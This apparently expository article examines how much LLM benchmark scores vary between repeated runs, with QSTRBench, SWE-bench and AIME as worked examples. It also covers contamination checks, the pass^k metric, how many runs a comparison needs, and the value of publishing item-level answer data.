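Wang's method detects the accidental tie described above. If two runs have the same score but the results on four questions changed, two in each direction, $s$ is zero when calculated from the overall scores and 0.014, the true value in that example, when calculated from the individual answers. The method needs no extra data, because the tester already has the answers. It assumes that the model's answers to different questions vary independently within a run, so it would miss a server fault that lowered a whole run's score.

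### Limits the authors concede

Blackwell and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only six models from four vendors, on two tests of one subject, and that other benchmarks may need more repeats. They did not vary the prompt, or study whether tense, grammatical person, vocabulary or language affects how much the answers vary. Their longer test already contains six grammatical persons, so they could have examined the effect of person without new runs.

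Later studies have begun to separate these sources. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance among questions, prompt versions and repeats. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studies prompt changes in detail but uses one run for each, so it cannot isolate run-to-run variation. The preprint suggests exploring Bayesian methods but does not use them. Besides the Bayesian work already described, *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025), which cites the preprint, offers a model that groups similar prompts.

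The authors warn that hosted systems may change without notice. This is their most serious warning for their own method, because a prediction interval assumes that future runs will come from the same system. Their data contain a failure of this kind, an unexplained gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo's averages in the main experiment and in the comparison of hosts. The gap is about nine times the margin from the main experiment's 30 runs.

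## What does the variation mean for claims that models are improving?

Run-to-run variation is far too small to explain the largest gains Cohn and Blackwell have recorded, but about as large as many of the gaps between rival models. Some results that repeat perfectly are still misleading because of the model's settings or training data.

### Gains too large for noise

In the 2024 compass study, the best of eight models on the Large test was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.595. A year later Cohn and Blackwell reported 0.92 for o1, or about 1,870 more correct answers out of 5,760. They ran o1 only once, so they have no interval for its score, but the most variable model in the preprint had a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs of this test, and the gain is more than sixty times that. The choice of questions can't explain the gain either, because the margin on the difference would be only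 about ±0.11 even if the 60 versions of each situation counted as one question.

The ambiguous road template lowers both scores. o1 scored 0.55 on it and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.41, so on the other five templates the best score rose from roughly 0.63 to 0.99. Most of o1's remaining errors are therefore on questions whose intended answer is debatable, and the test has little room left to measure further progress.

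Part of the gain may come from the prompt, which tells the model to reply only with the answer and adds "No yapping". A reasoning model like o1 can still work through the problem before it replies, but GPT-3.5 Turbo can't. Cohn and Blackwell now advise against the phrase for this reason.

Cohn and Blackwell's newer benchmark, QSTRBench, leaves more room for scores to rise. It has 1,806 questions about nine formal systems, or calculi, for reasoning about space and time, such as RCC-8, which describes how two regions touch, overlap or contain each other. A typical question gives the relations between x and y and between y and z, and asks for every possible relation between x and z. An incomplete list gets no credit. Cohn and Blackwell found that the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.06 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 0.92 (GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort) in two years. GPT-5.2's scores on three runs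 differed by less than half a percentage point.

Gaps between rival models can be too small to show which is better. On RCC-22, the hardest of the nine calculi, the preprint names Grok 4 as the best model, with 415 of 528 questions right in one run, and calls GPT-5.2 comparable. GPT-5.2 got 407, 415 and 408. From those three results, the preprint's formula predicts that one further GPT-5.2 run would fall between 388 and 432, so Grok 4's score is no evidence that it is the better model. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5.2 at default settings, 0.90 to 0.89, might persist over more runs, but it is smaller than the margin of about ±0.02 that the choice of questions puts on the gap between two such scores. Comparing the two models question by question might narrow that margin.

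### What more runs would not reveal

Between those two models OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which scored 0.22.

| Model | Score on QSTRBench | Output tokens per question | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.06 | 35 | not listed |
| GPT-5 | 0.90 | 4,149 | $77.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.22 | 24 | $2.70 |
| GPT-5.2, default | 0.89 | 1,845 | $49.82 |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 0.92 | 2,930 | $77.28 |

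Thirty runs of GPT-5.1 would probably have confirmed the low score with a narrow interval. The token counts better explain the low score. GPT-5.1 was the first OpenAI model to set its own reasoning length, and at 24 tokens per question it did almost no reasoning. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that OpenAI was still refining the part of the system that estimates question difficulty. A run of GPT-5.1 at a higher effort setting would have tested that idea, but they list none.

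The table also suggests that most of the rise from 0.06 to 0.92 depends on letting the model reason at length. GPT-5.2 at high effort wrote about 80 times as many tokens per question as GPT-3.5 Turbo, while GPT-5.1, which wrote fewer tokens than GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.22.

On the Large compass test, GPT-4.5 got all 4,800 questions from five of the templates right and all 960 road questions wrong. Cohn and Blackwell called this suspicious and wondered whether OpenAI had trained the model on their benchmark. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test questions or answers in training data. Cohn and Blackwell had raised the possibility in 2024, when they noted that one of them had used three of the templates as examples in talks, and that these might have reached OpenAI.

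The evidence that GPT-4.5 memorised the intended answers is mixed. If it had, it should have got the road questions right as well. But 91% of its answers to them fit the direction in which the road runs, and the rest were phrases such as "north-south", which also describe the road. GPT-4.5 seems to have consistently read an ambiguous question in the way that wasn't intended. Its perfect score on the other questions is also less surprising given that o1 scored 0.99, although GPT-4.5 is not a reasoning model. Repeated runs can't show whether it memorised the answers, because a model repeats a memorised answer at least as reliably as one it has worked out.

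Changing the questions is a better check. In an extended version of QSTRBench, Cohn and Blackwell replaced the names of the relations with invented seven-letter words, generated from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice*. This generally made little difference to o1's accuracy. When they swapped the names of RCC-8's relations among themselves, o1 still scored 0.80, so it was not relying only on memorized facts about the familiar names. It scored only 0.53 when they combined invented names with diagrams made of typed characters.

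The paper also includes some questions whose answers no model could have seen, because nobody had previously published the full list of conceptual neighbours for RCC-22. Two relations are conceptual neighbours if one can turn directly into the other as the regions move or change shape. GPT-5.2 at high effort got the neighbours of two of the 22 relations right in every run and those of sixteen wrong in every run. One would expect this if models rely on published material, but the questions are also hard in themselves. One relation has 15 neighbours, and the model must list them all.

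### Right on average, wrong on some runs

A model's total score can stay steady while its answers to individual questions change. On RCC-22 as a whole, GPT-5.2 averaged 78%, but it answered only 67% of the questions correctly in all three runs. It must therefore have answered at least 80 questions correctly in one run and incorrectly in another, although its total number of correct answers never varied by more than eight. Cohn and Blackwell think this might indicate guessing. On the calculi for compass directions and for points in time, however, it answered every question correctly in every run.

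Research on AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with software tools, has standard measures for this. Suppose an agent succeeds in $s$ of its $m$ attempts at a task. For $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $m$, the probabilities that all of them succeed and that at least one succeeds are

$$P_{\text{all}} = \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k} \qquad\qquad P_{\text{any}} = 1-\binom{m-s}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}$$

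Pass^k is the probability that a model gets a task right on all k attempts, averaged over all tasks, and pass@k is the average probability that it gets a task right at least once in k attempts. GPT-5.2's pass^3 on RCC-22 is 67%.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, calculated both for three open models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. An agent built on DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the issues on a single attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. A company that wants to leave such an agent unsupervised should care most about the last figure, which leaderboards rarely show.

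Scores on individual tasks can vary even more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. This is one task, chosen as an illustration, so it is little evidence of how common such large differences are.

### Small gains in coding and mathematics

Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model in two software harnesses and at two temperatures, ten times per combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation.

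A changed token made little difference in the Feynman example, but it can lead to larger differences with an agent, which acts on what it writes. In two runs at temperature zero, a Qwen model tackled the same issue in Django, a web framework, and wrote the same first 93 tokens. It then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the issue.

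To find out how many runs a comparison needs, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the true gap between two agents. To detect the gap 80% of the time at the usual 0.05 threshold, each agent needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With their median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, that is 9 runs for a gap of two points and 36 for a gap of one. Many papers claim improvements of two or three points from one run of each system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that this spread is not a universal constant and that testers should measure their own. The best model in the study solved only about 64% of the issues, and one that solves nearly all of them would have less room to vary.

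These results don't fit the preprint's advice well. Three runs are too few here, and setting the temperature to zero cut DeepSWE-preview's score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%. Blackwell and colleagues did warn that other benchmarks might need more repeats.

Short mathematics tests are even noisier. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models with 20 different seeds each. The 2024 AIME competition, one of their tests, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds over three points. They report a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, since the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 with 30 independent answers. In their main results, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 7.

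They then retested published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for each AIME test. The table below compares some of these models with the ones they started from. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS2, reinforcement learning | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
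| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting point) | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 |
| LIMR, reinforcement learning | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (starting point) | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker, worked solutions | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. Among the models other groups trained this way from R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across tests. Even so, if each model were run only once, DeepScaleR would score below the model it was trained from about 15% of the time by chance.

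LIMR's ten-point gain on the 2024 questions is significant, but it vanished on the 2025 questions. The authors attribute this to overfitting. More runs on the 2024 test would not have revealed the problem and would only have made the gain look more secure. Training on worked solutions from larger models held up much better on both tests, so the study doesn't support the general claim that progress in reasoning is noise.

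The same models also scored differently on different computers. Across five computing clusters, one model's average on AIME 2024 varied by up to eight points. Some of that is chance, since even after averaging ten runs on each cluster, the highest and lowest of the five averages would typically differ by four or five points from noise alone.

The authors recommend at least ten seeds for tests this short. With ten runs and R1-Distill's standard deviation, the preprint's margin is still about ±5 points, and meeting its 0.01 target would take roughly 700 runs. A tester would do better to find more questions than to run that many repeats. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that between 59% and 95% of the variance on a code benchmark, depending on the model, came from differences between questions, which repeats can't remove. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow the margin for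 a model's general ability by about 23% at best and under 3% at worst.

The same error affects claims that a model outperforms people. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of 37 detective-style questions, placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance. The interval was 96 to 98 when it included only run-to-run variation. After also accounting for the small samples of questions and people, *Watson & Holmes* could claim with 95% confidence only that GPT-5 was at the 86th percentile or higher. It placed another model at the 53rd percentile, with an interval from 0 to 91.

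### What Cohn and Blackwell could afford

Cohn and Blackwell have not always been able to follow the preprint's advice. In the 2025 compass paper, the older models and o1 were each run only once. Running QSTRBench once on the models with listed prices cost $1,031, including $560 for o1. Microsoft and Google DeepMind paid much of this. Judging by the fractional averages in Cohn and Blackwell's table of errors, about ten of the 33 configurations had repeated runs. Price doesn't explain every missing repeat, since Llama 3.3 cost $0.24 a run and apparently still got only one.

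They ask readers to treat comparisons that involve single runs as "indicative". They also concede that the questions aren't fully independent, because the same relations and three kinds of question recur. The overall score also depends on the mix of questions. Two of the nine calculi supply two thirds of them, and weighting all nine calculi equally would raise GPT-5.2's score from 0.92 to roughly 0.95, a bigger change than any between its runs.

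They set the temperature to zero where they could, but this was not possible for o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4.5.

Cohn and Blackwell have been more thorough about records. Blackwell's program Golem keeps its logs in a plain text format that other software can read. For QSTRBench, they published every request and response, with times, token counts and any reasoning text that the vendor supplied. Readers can use these records to see that GPT-5.1 barely reasoned, or to count the questions that GPT-5.2 got right every time. Someone who thinks the marking is too strict can give partial credit to the stored answers without paying for another run.

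Such records are still unusual. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) classed 64 studies as non-reproducible, which left five to rerun. Two of those five reproduced in part, and three did not reproduce. Eight studies identified their model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM".

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that releasing answers to individual questions should become standard, much as Cohn and his co-authors had urged in *Science*. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test questions. Published questions and answers can end up in training data, but they consider that risk manageable. It is easier to manage for tests like Cohn and Blackwell's, because a program can generate new versions with different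 names or scenarios.

Few papers other than Cohn and Blackwell's own appear to use the prediction interval. Other groups that repeat their tests tend to use different statistics. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which ran coding agents 52 times per combination on a single task, uses Miller's approximations and follows the recommendations of Bjarnason and colleagues. *Don't Pass@𝑘* proposes Bayesian intervals, adding runs until the intervals are narrow enough, and declares a difference between two models only if their intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise scores, this rule requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as an ordinary significance test would.

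QSTRBench's scores are also going out of date. The newest model tested dates from December 2025, and nobody appears to have published results for later ones, so the score of 0.92 doesn't show what current models can do. In 2024, Cohn and Blackwell called any such evaluation a snapshot, after OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 Turbo twice in seven months.
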